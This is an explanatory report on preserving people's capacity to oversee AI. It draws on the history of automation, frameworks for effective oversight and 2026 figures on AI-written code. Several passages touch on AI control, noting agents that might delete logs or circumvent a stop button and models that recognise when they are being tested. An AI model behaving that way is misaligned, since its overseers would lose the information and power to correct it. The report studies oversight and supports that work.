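# Human oversight capacity as a safety target: keeping people able to question, audit and correct AI

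## Human oversight of AI and the lessons of earlier automation

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong or may do harm. These people, called overseers, include users checking a chatbot's answers, company reviewers, auditors and public officials. Research on AI safety has mostly studied how accurate the systems are and whether they behave as their developers intended. But oversight also depends on the overseers, who may lack the knowledge, time or authority to catch a fault, or may have all three and not make the effort.

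Suppose a hospital runs its breast-screening scans through software that marks suspicious areas. A radiologist decides whether each mark shows a possible tumour or harmless tissue. The software will also miss some tumours, and to find those the radiologist has to read the rest of the image as if the software had never run. That is hard to keep up over a long day, because nothing on the screen prompts the radiologist to check the unmarked areas.

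Code review is a typical case inside the companies that build AI. An engineer asks a coding program to fix a fault in the software that scores a new model's test answers. The program reads the files, changes several of them, runs the tests and returns its changes with a short summary. Once the engineer approves, the changes merge into the code that everyone at the company uses. Suppose the fix also drops crashed runs from the average. The tests still pass and the summary reads well, but the model's scores are now too high. To catch the error, the engineer has to know how the scoring should work and read the changes closely enough to see that it no longer works that way.

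### Agents and the "human in the loop"

The coding program in this example is an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as file editors or web browsers to work toward a goal through many steps, without a person directing each one. It usually has a language model at its core. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how the overseer's job has grown as systems have become more like agents. Older systems produced a single output, such as a risk score, and the overseer checked whether it was right. Chatbots produce long texts or code, often with no single correct answer to check against. Agents add intermediate actions, which they take faster than a person can review, and some of those actions, such as deleting a file or sending private data somewhere, do harm before anyone sees a final result. Testing before release helps only partly, because developers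 build agents to be flexible and nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do.

The usual remedy is to keep a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the system's operation by giving feedback, checking outputs or making decisions. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to several traditions that have since merged. In aviation, the human in the loop was there to prevent unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise grave actions; and in machine learning, to provide corrections that became training data. The user of an AI agent may now have all of these roles at once, while also doing their own work.

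The agent pauses, asks for permission, and continues when the user clicks. After enough of these requests, many users stop paying close attention to what they approve, a pattern known as approval fatigue. A human is still in the loop, in the sense that the agent cannot proceed without the click.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Little of this is new. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who had studied industrial plant operators, published "Ironies of Automation" in the journal *Automatica*. The paper covers chemical works, steel mills and flight decks, and most writing about people who supervise machines still starts from it.

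In this argument, the designer regards the human operator as slow and unreliable, and so automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and has the new duty of watching the machine and taking over if it fails.

When automation takes over a process, the operator loses practice. Bainbridge distinguished the loss of manual skill from the loss of knowledge. A practised operator brings a process to a new temperature or pressure with a few smooth adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. Knowledge also depends on practice, because people recall what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. An operator who only watches gets neither the repetition nor the feedback.

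People are also bad at monitoring. Bainbridge drew on wartime and post-war vigilance research, which found that even highly motivated people cannot sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but someone then has to notice when an alarm has stopped working.

When the machine cannot handle a situation, the operator has to act. Such situations are abnormal, so they require more skill than routine operation, yet the operator has less practice than before and no current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over in an emergency does not have that time.

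The paper makes two other points that bear closely on AI. The first is that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. If the machine weighs more variables than a person can, or decides faster, the operator cannot retrace its decisions and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The second is that the first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand and drew on that experience, which their successors would lack. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, where people hardly ever need to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

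The paper is an argument based on what psychologists knew about skill and attention, and it includes no new experiment. The ironies concern the failures that remain after automation, and whether the operator can still deal with them. They don't imply that automation makes things more dangerous overall. Airliners have become far safer over the same decades in which their cockpits became more automated.

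### Three terms from the cockpit and the control room

Later research on automation gave names to the ways in which supervision fails, and the literature on AI oversight has taken them over.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. A pilot shows this bias by shutting down an engine solely because a warning light reports a fire, when the temperature gauge and every other instrument for that engine read normal. A pilot also shows it by missing a real fault that is plain on the gauges because no warning light came on. A radiologist makes the same mistake of omission by skimming the parts of a scan that the software left unmarked.

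*Situation awareness*, in the standard account by the engineer Mica Endsley, is a person's ability to perceive the relevant facts, understand what they mean and project what will happen next. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant lacked it during the 1979 accident, although they were at their posts and working hard. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The operators thought the valve was shut because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument suggested that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted.

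The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the drop in performance when a person whom automation has reduced to monitoring has to take over. It combines lost skill with lost situation awareness. A frequent example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, with unreliable speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The crew never recognised the stall, though a warning sounded repeatedly, and the aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died. The frozen probes and confusing displays also contributed, so the out-of-the-loop problem doesn't fully explain the accident, but the sequence closely matches the one Bainbridge had described.

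Mitchell and colleagues argue that the irony applies fully to AI agents, and that prolonged use of AI erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Theirs is a position paper, and the evidence on skill is more mixed than this suggests. Reviewing code should also be easier than rescuing a falling aircraft, because an engineer can take an hour or a day to rebuild their understanding of the code. Whether engineers keep that advantage depends on how much code is waiting for review.

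### The position in 2026

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts lines in production that the company can attribute to Claude. Some of the other code is auto-generated, so people typed only part of the remainder.

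At Google, 75% of new code is "AI-generated and approved by engineers", chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote in a Google post (2026). Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (April 2026) puts the share at 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives a figure of 80% for OpenAI, citing an interview with its president, Greg Brockman. The two companies probably count differently, so their exact ranking means little. Google's wording is useful because it mentions engineers' approval, but it doesn't specify how much of the code they read or understood before approving it.

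The volume of code has also grown. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It is a less misleading measure of the reviewer's burden, because more code means more to read. The company reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it merges. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. This is a real gain, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but someone else would still have to find the other two thirds.

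AI's role now extends beyond writing code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* aims to measure how much of the company's research and development AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. Bodkin and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of that work and AI is at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from start to finish after a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of this without understanding the output.

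OpenAI's figures show the same trend. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour; before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. Yet people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so human steering still matters to the outcome. At Anthropic, the rate at which staff correct or take over from Claude has been falling for a year, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that the code works. That is probably right, at least in part, but the rate would also fall if people had begun to check less, and the rate alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

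Some people at AI companies think they are checking less. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, writes in the *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. In a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, he adds that researchers increasingly depend on the models even to perceive the world, and that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic quotes an unnamed employee who describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Another had not written any code in about five months. These engineers learned to do the work by hand, as Bainbridge's first generation of supervisors did, but people now entering the field may not.

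This testimony comes from a handful of people and cannot show how common the experience is. Selsam's statement is mainly about models increasingly recognising when someone is testing them, which means good behaviour in a test proves less and less. Selsam also cautions against overstating how far AI has sped up research outside coding. Still, Selsam is describing a change from the inside, and engineers who lose the ability to follow the code need different help from those who stop making the effort.

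People outside the companies also have trouble getting the facts. The evaluation group METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

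Researchers long expected human oversight to falter when AI began to produce work too difficult for experts to judge. Methods that use AI to help people supervise such work are called scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before difficulty does. An expert may be able to understand any given change but lack the time to understand most of them. The figures from the three companies make this argument plausible.

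What do people need to oversee AI? How can anyone measure whether they have it, when an approval looks the same whether or not the approver understood the decision? Other AI systems also increasingly do AI monitoring, which means watching an AI system's outputs, actions or reasoning for faults. How does the human side of oversight relate to that monitoring?

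## What the capacity to oversee consists of

An overseer may miss an error because they can't catch it or because they don't try. Distinguishing these cases requires separate terms for what overseers can do, what they actually do and what the risks require.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable definition of oversight, meant to help track whether people keep up as AI takes over more of the research and development (R&D) behind new AI systems. Under this definition, a person or organisation has oversight of that process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it to get the outputs they want, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors. Control is an activity, so a researcher who could explain every step of a training run but never checks one understands the process without overseeing it.

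### Capacity, demand and the gap

Oversight demand is the amount of oversight the process needs, and oversight achieved is the amount it gets. The difference is the oversight gap, which is what Chan and colleagues ultimately care about. Oversight capacity is the ability to achieve oversight. It includes the expertise to understand the process and the resources to control it, such as working hours and monitoring tools. A company may have this capacity but not use it, for example if it employs enough skilled reviewers but skips reviews to save money or out of negligence.

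Chan and colleagues define these terms for AI R&D only, but they apply to other uses of AI with little change. A welfare office that ranks claims with software also has some rankings that need a second look, staff who can check some of them, and a smaller number that the staff do check. Agreeing on demand is harder in these other settings, because checking takes money and time, and people weigh those differently. A claimant will probably want more checking than the office's finance director. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether demand is rising or falling, and leave open how high it should be.

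Here is an invented example. The output of a company's coding agents calls for 100 careful reviews a day. The reviewers have time for 48 and do 20, so the gap is 80. Of those 80 reviews, the staff could not have done 52 (100 − 48), and could have done 28 but didn't (48 − 20). With *D* for demand, *C* for capacity and *A* for oversight achieved, and as long as capacity does not exceed demand:

*D* − *A* = (*D* − *C*) + (*C* − *A*)

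The first bracket measures missing capacity, and the second measures unused capacity. The table shows how changing one number at a time affects the invented company.

| | Demand | Capacity | Achieved | Gap | Missing capacity | Unused capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 48 | 20 | 80 | 52 | 28 |
| Twice the reviewing hours, same habits | 100 | 96 | 20 | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| Reviewers use all their time | 100 | 48 | 48 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
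| Agents' output needs half as many reviews | 50 | 48 | 20 | 30 | 2 | 28 |

Doubling the hours achieves nothing here, because the extra hours would go unused like the existing ones. A company that knew only the size of the gap could easily spend its money on more hours.

Reviewing the 20 riskiest changes may prevent more harm than reviewing 48 picked at random. Capacity also depends on knowledge as well as time. If the reviewers have time for 48 changes but know the relevant code well enough to judge only 30 of them, their capacity is 30, and more hours will not raise it.

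AI can raise or lower all of these numbers. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave extensive logs and that a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. AI tools can help with the checking, and agents that take over routine coding leave researchers more time for it. But AI-generated results may be harder to follow, companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose their detailed knowledge of the code. Demand for oversight also rises if agents produce more work or if faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. Automation can also widen the gap if researchers spend the time it frees on making AI more capable.

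### Four conditions for an effective overseer

The example assumed that a "careful review" is effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out what a person needs for oversight to be effective. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if four conditions hold: some available action would avert it, they can carry out that action, they know about both the risk and the action, and they want to avert the risk.

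*Causal power* is the power to change the relevant part of the system or its effects. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a program that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation and report the problem to the supplier. A person has no causal power if they can only watch, or if they have only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work or the chance to raise objections that nobody acts on. An unattractive option still counts as a real one, such as halting a whole production line when doing so is expensive.

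*Epistemic access* means that the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Some risks also require knowledge of social norms, since a person who doesn't know what would be unfair to an applicant can't spot an unfair ranking. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are typically either domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or people specially trained to detect AI failures. A radiologist may not know how the software tends to fail, and a specialist in software failures may not be able to read a scan.

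*Self-control* means the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep or monotonous work, such as monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, can remove it. A worker who hits the stop button by reflex as a robot arm swings toward a colleague still counts as self-controlled.

An overseer has *fitting intentions* when they want to reduce the risks, with proper regard for everyone else's interests. An unmotivated overseer lacks these intentions. So does a racist overseer who overrides an admissions program whenever it ranks people of colour highly, and competence makes that overseer more dangerous. A job description can also give an overseer conflicting aims. A hiring manager who has to invite the strongest candidates and also correct the software's unfairness may find that correcting it means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

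On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for dealing with the risk. An effective overseer also has fitting intentions. The first three conditions match oversight capacity fairly well, and fitting intentions correspond to the motivation to oversee. Competence is not a fifth condition because it works through the others, by making a person more likely to know what is happening and to use their power well.

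Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because a factory and an admissions office need different things. The drawback is that a hospital gets a list of things to look for but no threshold for deciding whether its oversight is good enough.

### Monitoring and intervening

In the summer of 2025, researchers from several of these fields met for a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) reports that a working group there adopted the four conditions. The group also stressed that training, design and organisational conditions are necessary for effective oversight but are not themselves oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the framework that came out of the seminar, which describes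 what has to go right while someone is overseeing a particular system.

The framework from Gaube and colleagues divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. It treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for signs of a problem among many cues that mean nothing. Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions, which are easiest to see in one of their examples, software that checks head scans for bleeding.

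*Information availability* means the relevant cues reach the overseer in time. If the software has become less accurate on scans from a new machine, the only sign may be in monthly statistics that the radiologist never receives. *Information detection* means the overseer notices the cue, which a cluttered screen or a long shift can prevent. *Information interpretation* means the overseer works out what the cue implies. A radiologist might notice a faint bright patch, see that the software rates bleeding as unlikely, and wrongly conclude that the patch is harmless. The patient's bleed goes untreated in all three cases, but sending the radiologist the statistics would help only in the first, and a cleaner screen only in the second.

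Intervening has two preconditions. *Oversight capability* covers the overseer's authority, skill, willingness to act, grasp of the situation and coordination with other overseers. *Intervention feasibility* means that a suitable action is available and would address the risk without taking too much effort, time or money. A radiologist can correct one faulty report from AI software. Rechecking every scan from scratch might be just as safe, but it would leave the hospital little reason to use the software.

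Some faults can't be detected by checking one output at a time, so Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects the current patient's report. In the systemic layer, developers track the software's performance across many patients and retrain it when accuracy drops. In the compliance layer, an officer checks that the hospital is meeting its legal and contractual duties and can demand changes. One person may work in more than one layer, and a radiologist who keeps seeing the same error can report it to the developers.

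*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why the layers matter for AI agents. The head of a research group has an agent that handles correspondence and turns down meetings. Each refusal is reasonable because the slot is taken or the topic is peripheral. Over a week, however, the refusals fall mostly on students asking for supervision, because students tend to write at short notice. The head regards mentoring as a central duty and would never have agreed to this. Someone reviewing the refusals one at a time could have approved them all without finding anything wrong.

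Baum and colleagues conclude that overseers of agents must do more of their work before the agent acts. Overseers would write down the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and the situations in which it must ask a person. Afterwards, they would inspect the record and revise the instructions. Writing these instructions takes a different ability from spotting a bad output. The overseer has to state commitments that a human secretary would pick up by working in the office, and has to do so before knowing which of them will matter.

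### Presence, authority, literacy and compliant AI

Organisations often point to a person's presence in the process as evidence that people can oversee a system. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two positions that person can have. A human *in* the loop must contribute before the system can produce a decision. A human *on* the loop can stop the system or change the result, but the system runs by default. Neither position is enough for oversight. Baum and Laux count someone as an overseer only if that person is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the system and intervene in order to reduce the risks substantially. A user with approval fatigue, who clicks through an agent's requests without judgement, therefore doesn't count.

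Under their definition, an overseer may achieve oversight by watching for a whole day and rightly changing nothing. The outputs are the same as if no one had been watching, but a good overseer would have caught a defective one. A count of interventions would therefore miss much of the oversight that takes place.

Being present can even weaken a person's capacity to oversee, because someone who works through a system all day may come to see the problem as the system presents it. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who oversees software that warns of deteriorating patients and who, over time, comes to judge danger the way the software does. The clinician can still override an alert, but the judgement behind the override may have the same blind spots as the software. Epistemic access therefore requires some source of knowledge other than the system under review.

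Legal authority is only part of the capacity to oversee, though people easily mistake it for the whole. Rules can give an official the right to overrule a program without giving them the time or knowledge to exercise that right. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that a human be able to override the system, which goes further than requiring a human to be present. Even overseers who have this power may hesitate to use it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that if overseers must file a report whenever they override an output, some will let doubtful outputs stand for fear that they couldn't justify the change. People also seem to notice when they have no real authority. In a simulated drone oversight experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal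 link between themselves and a crash than participants with a meaningful choice did.

General AI literacy, meaning an understanding of how AI systems work and how to use them responsibly, is also not enough. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) argue that it equips people to operate within existing systems but not to question or redirect them. They want schools and professional training to cultivate oversight as a capacity in its own right, including reflection, ethical judgement and the habit of pausing before acting. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether such teaching works, and the capacity it describes is so broad that a test would be hard to design. They are right about the limits of literacy, though perhaps for a simpler reason than they suggest, which is that general knowledge of AI doesn't include what a particular system is supposed to do. An engineer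 can know exactly how a language model produces text and still not know that a company's scoring software ought to count crashed runs.

The last candidate is an AI system that accepts correction, a property AI safety researchers call corrigibility. This property belongs to the machine, and even a perfectly corrigible agent's ability to stop on command is of little use if nobody can see that it should stop. Baum and colleagues draw on a philosophical account of meaningful human control that sets one condition for the system and one for people. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons change. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

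Chan and colleagues likewise treat misaligned behaviour, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions, as something that raises the demand for oversight without changing the capacity for it. This distinction works well for an agent whose mistakes are visible, but less well for one that deletes its logs or gets around the stop button, because such an agent also takes away the information and causal power on which its overseers' capacity depends. That is one reason to build logging and shutdown so that they don't rely on the agent's cooperation.

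### Oversight and control

This report has so far used "oversight" for both watching and stepping in, as most writing on AI does. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, think that this broad usage lets companies and regulators promise more than they can deliver. They reserve *control* for operational measures taken before or during a system's use to prevent failures, such as programmed limits or a person who can halt the system. They use *oversight* for work done after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, to find and correct failures and give people reasons to avoid future ones. A fixed dose limit on an infusion pump is control, and a review of last month's dosing errors is oversight. They call the two together *supervision*.

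The distinction between oversight and control is not always sharp. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with human inspectors at the end who reject faulty products. The inspectors oversee the line if the two count as separate systems, but if they form one system, the inspectors are its control mechanism. The choice depends partly on how managers document the process. Manheim and Homewood also recognise active oversight, in which a person watches in real time and triggers a control when something looks wrong. This is close to what other authors mean by human oversight in general.

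The distinction between control and oversight is still useful because their timing differs. Control has to happen in time to prevent harm, while oversight after the fact can be slow if someone can reverse the damage, as when a bank discovers a fraud a day later and cancels the payment. Both depend on the ability to detect failures, which Manheim and Homewood regard as the fundamental requirement of oversight. They doubt that anyone can meaningfully oversee an AI system's changes to a complex codebase in real time, since even the developers often don't understand what a change will affect. Automated tests can help before the change goes in, and human oversight may have to come later.

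### Hard cases

By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, an expert who can see that an agent is going wrong but has no stop button is a mere observer and therefore ineffective. But an expert can also have causal power through other people. If a colleague will halt the agent within a minute of a phone call, the expert has that power. If the only channel is an email that nobody opens until Monday, it is a pseudo-option for any harm that happens on Saturday. An auditor who studies the logs afterwards needs no stop button, provided that someone acts on the findings. The same expert can therefore have enough capacity to deal with slow or reversible harms but none to prevent a fast, permanent one.

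A manager who has a stop button but doesn't understand the agent's work can halt the agent at any moment but can't tell when to. Appointing more managers of the same kind won't help. Manheim and Homewood observe that further review can make up for fallible reviewers, but not for reviewers who lack the understanding to find a given type of failure. Sometimes, however, the manager needs to know very little. If the instruction is to stop the agent whenever an alarm shows it sending customer data outside the company, the manager knows enough to deal with that risk. This capacity doesn't extend to any other risk, and it lasts only as long as someone else keeps the alarm working.

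Joint understanding is harder to classify. Suppose an agent changes how a company records failed test runs. A data engineer knows that the new format leaves crashed runs blank. An evaluation researcher knows that the scoring program skips blanks, and that it should count crashes as failures. Neither knows enough alone to tell that the scores are now too high, but they would find the error in a five-minute conversation.

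Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight for a single person. Several people can share responsibility if each of them meets the conditions, but the definition would need adapting for a group whose members meet them only together. The tracing condition also requires at least one person who understands the system. Gaube and colleagues, by contrast, expect oversight to be distributed across people and count coordination as part of capability. No one person understands all of a big company's code, so it seems reasonable to say that a team can have a capacity that no member has. But the team has it only if its members would actually talk to each other before the harm occurs, and if someone would then be entitled to act. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the problem to the other. A team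 can also lose this capacity when one employee resigns.

The last case is a reviewer who has the knowledge, time and authority to reject a faulty change but doesn't care. For Chan and colleagues, this is unused capacity. For Sterz and colleagues, the reviewer meets every condition except fitting intentions, and is therefore ineffective but fully responsible for the result. Under Gaube and colleagues' definition, which includes willingness in capability, the reviewer is not capable of intervening. That definition makes some sense, since an employer who wants to know whether a fault will get through has to consider willingness too. But it is better to separate capability from willingness when choosing a remedy, because more training would not help this reviewer, and a bonus for careful work would not help the manager who doesn't understand the system.

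In practice, it is often unclear whether an overseer can't check carefully or won't. After months in which a system has been reliable and lapses of attention have had no consequences, overseers may stop checking, which psychologists call learned carelessness. Sterz and colleagues allow that this could be a failure of self-control or of intentions. The reviewer may not know which. Cutting the daily load from 150 changes to 15 would give some indication. If the reviewer then reads them closely, the problem was probably overload, but if they still skim, there is some other reason.

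## The argument for making human capacity a safety target

AI developers already treat some properties of their systems as safety targets. They specify, for example, how reliably a model must refuse to help someone build a weapon, measure this before release, and delay the release if the model falls short. The proposal is to treat people's capacity to oversee AI in the same way. The case for it has five premises:

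1. AI systems will go on having faults that someone has to find, and someone has to set and revise their goals.
2. Part of that work has to rest on people who can judge a system without relying on it.
3. People lose this ability, or never gain it, as AI takes over the work.
4. The organisations that use AI will not maintain the ability unless something makes them.
5. It is possible to measure and preserve the ability at an acceptable cost.

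If all five premises hold, there is good reason to specify, measure and protect oversight capacity. Premises 1 and 2 are mainly matters of argument, while studies could largely settle the other three.

### Two insurers

Suppose two insurers, Alder and Birch, buy the same AI system to decide home insurance claims. For two years it is very reliable at both. Alder keeps six adjusters, who decide a random sample of claims each week before they see the system's decisions. Birch has let its adjusters go. Then the supplier updates the system, and at each company it starts refusing 400 valid burst-pipe claims a week, sending a polite and plausible letter with each refusal. Alder's adjusters notice within a week. Birch finds out after 26 weeks, when the complaints reach a regulator.

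During the two good years, no test of the AI could have told the two companies apart. Yet Alder was safer, as a building with working smoke detectors is safer even in a year without a fire. Birch wrongly refused 10,000 more claims than Alder (25 × 400). If an update goes wrong like this once in ten years, Alder's adjusters prevent an average of 1,000 wrongful refusals a year, a benefit the company can weigh against their salaries.

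The example shows that the ability to detect a change is part of safety, but not that people have to do the detecting. Birch could have used another supplier's system to decide a sample of claims again. Premise 2 has to give a reason why such a check would not always be enough.

### Premise 1: faults and goals

Some developers accept in their own documents that faults will continue. A model specification sets out how a model should behave. The one in *SIGMA* (2026) justifies human oversight on the ground that training may leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values that it is unaware of. Even an honest model could not report such faults.

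*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses computability theory to prove that developers cannot rule out every such fault in advance. For any computer program, there could be an AI system that simulates the program and switches to a different goal if the program halts. A method that could always tell whether such a system would keep its goal forever could also tell whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that. Li and colleagues conclude that checks have to continue while a system runs. But the theorem covers a class of systems over an unlimited future, and a company may only need to know about one system for the next month. People can't always tell whether a program will halt either, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer human checks to automatic ones.

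Li and colleagues also work out how far apart the checks can be. They divide an agent's work into steps, such as one cycle of editing and testing code. Suppose each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier steps were correct. Then a run of *L* steps is entirely correct with probability at least *p*^*L*. If that guarantee must not fall below a target *τ*, the longest run between checks is

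*L*\* = ⌊ln *τ* / ln *p*⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With *p* = 0.95 and *τ* = 0.5, the agent can take 13 steps between checks. With *p* = 0.999 it can take 692. A sceptic about premise 1 can therefore admit that faults will never vanish and still expect them to become too rare to be worth a person's time.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, replies that rare failures add up when a system runs millions of times and can spread if systems copy themselves or influence one another. The arithmetic is right, since one fault in a million decisions still means 1,000 faults in a billion. Whether those faults are worth the effort of finding depends on how much harm they do, and in much routine work they probably aren't.

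The part of premise 1 about goals is harder to reject, because even a faultless system gets its goal from somewhere. Li and colleagues argue that the authority to set or revise a goal must trace back to a person or institution, even when software applies it. They cite the case of an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a passenger that the airline accepted claims for a discounted fare after the trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected this.

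A board needs little skill to use its authority, and it can approve a goal in an afternoon. But to revise the goal sensibly, its members have to know what the system has been doing. For example, "settle valid claims quickly" can sound fine to members who don't know which claims the system treats as valid.

### Premise 2: people who can judge independently

Li and colleagues' main argument for outside checks is that the record of a system's inputs, outputs and internal states may not show whether the system kept to its goal. Suppose two runs leave identical records, but the system kept to its goal in one and drifted from it in the other. A monitor that reads only the record must judge both runs the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. More monitors reading the same record don't help. For instance, a made-up reference in a scientific paper can look exactly like a real one, and only a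 search of the literature can expose it. Li and colleagues cite a finding that early in 2026 about one in 277 biomedical papers cited a work that doesn't exist.

Li and colleagues call the point where outside information or a human-authorised standard enters the system an "anchor". An anchor need not be a person; a database can confirm a reference, and a sensor can confirm that a valve is shut. They accept that automatic checks can take over once people have validated them, and that for tasks such as proof checking, the need for anchors during operation can fall almost to zero. They also cite experiments in which a weaker, trusted model and a limited number of human audits made a stronger, untrusted model safer to use. Their argument about records is therefore a good argument for independent checks, but it does not establish that the checks must be human.

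Human checks can make results worse. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Reviewers miss errors and sometimes replace correct answers with wrong ones. Gaube and colleagues account for this by defining effective oversight as oversight that also reduces the risks human intervention adds.

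A narrower version of premise 2 still holds after these concessions: someone has to establish that the automatic checks work. Birch's second system might have been trained on similar data and misread the same clause in the policy. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model cannot secretly work against its developers, lists shared failures as one way AI systems differ from human employees. Birch could add a third system to check the second, but eventually it must either trust a system that nobody has tested or ask someone who knows what a correct decision looks like. Some cases also have no correct answer until people settle on one, such as whether it counts as an accident when a pipe freezes because the owner never insulated it.

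This version requires far fewer people than reading every output would, but they need to know more. How good they are also matters a great deal. Suppose each check corrects faulty work with probability at least *q* and leaves correct work alone. Li and colleagues show that the chance that at least one of *k* checks leaves an error in place is at most

1 − [*p*^*L* + (1 − *p*^*L*)*q*]^*k*

A 100-step task with a check every 13 steps has eight checks. With *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.99, the limit is 3.8%. If *q* falls to 0.9, the limit rises to 33%, and at 0.5 it reaches 89%. The inputs are illustrative and the results are upper limits, but they show how a moderate decline in the checkers' ability could undo most of the protection.

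### Premise 3: whether overseeing wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues give the strongest version of premise 3: "Oversight degrades the overseer." They extend Bainbridge's point about lost practice to habits of judgement, such as looking for evidence and comparing explanations. Overseers who lose these habits fall back on shortcuts. In one study they cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

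Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. A tired overseer may approve a doubtful plan because it reads well, when an alert one would have withheld approval. If such approvals count as success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will make the next overseer even less likely to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

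The slogan overstates the evidence, much of which concerns people who use AI to do a task rather than people who check it. Alder's adjusters practise their skill while overseeing the system, because they decide each claim before seeing its answer. A lawyer who only reads contracts drafted by AI, an example from the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, gets much less practice. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) likewise attributes the danger to "unstructured delegation", where AI takes over evaluation and people gain no new role that keeps their judgement in use. Premise 3 is therefore probably true of only some ways of overseeing AI.

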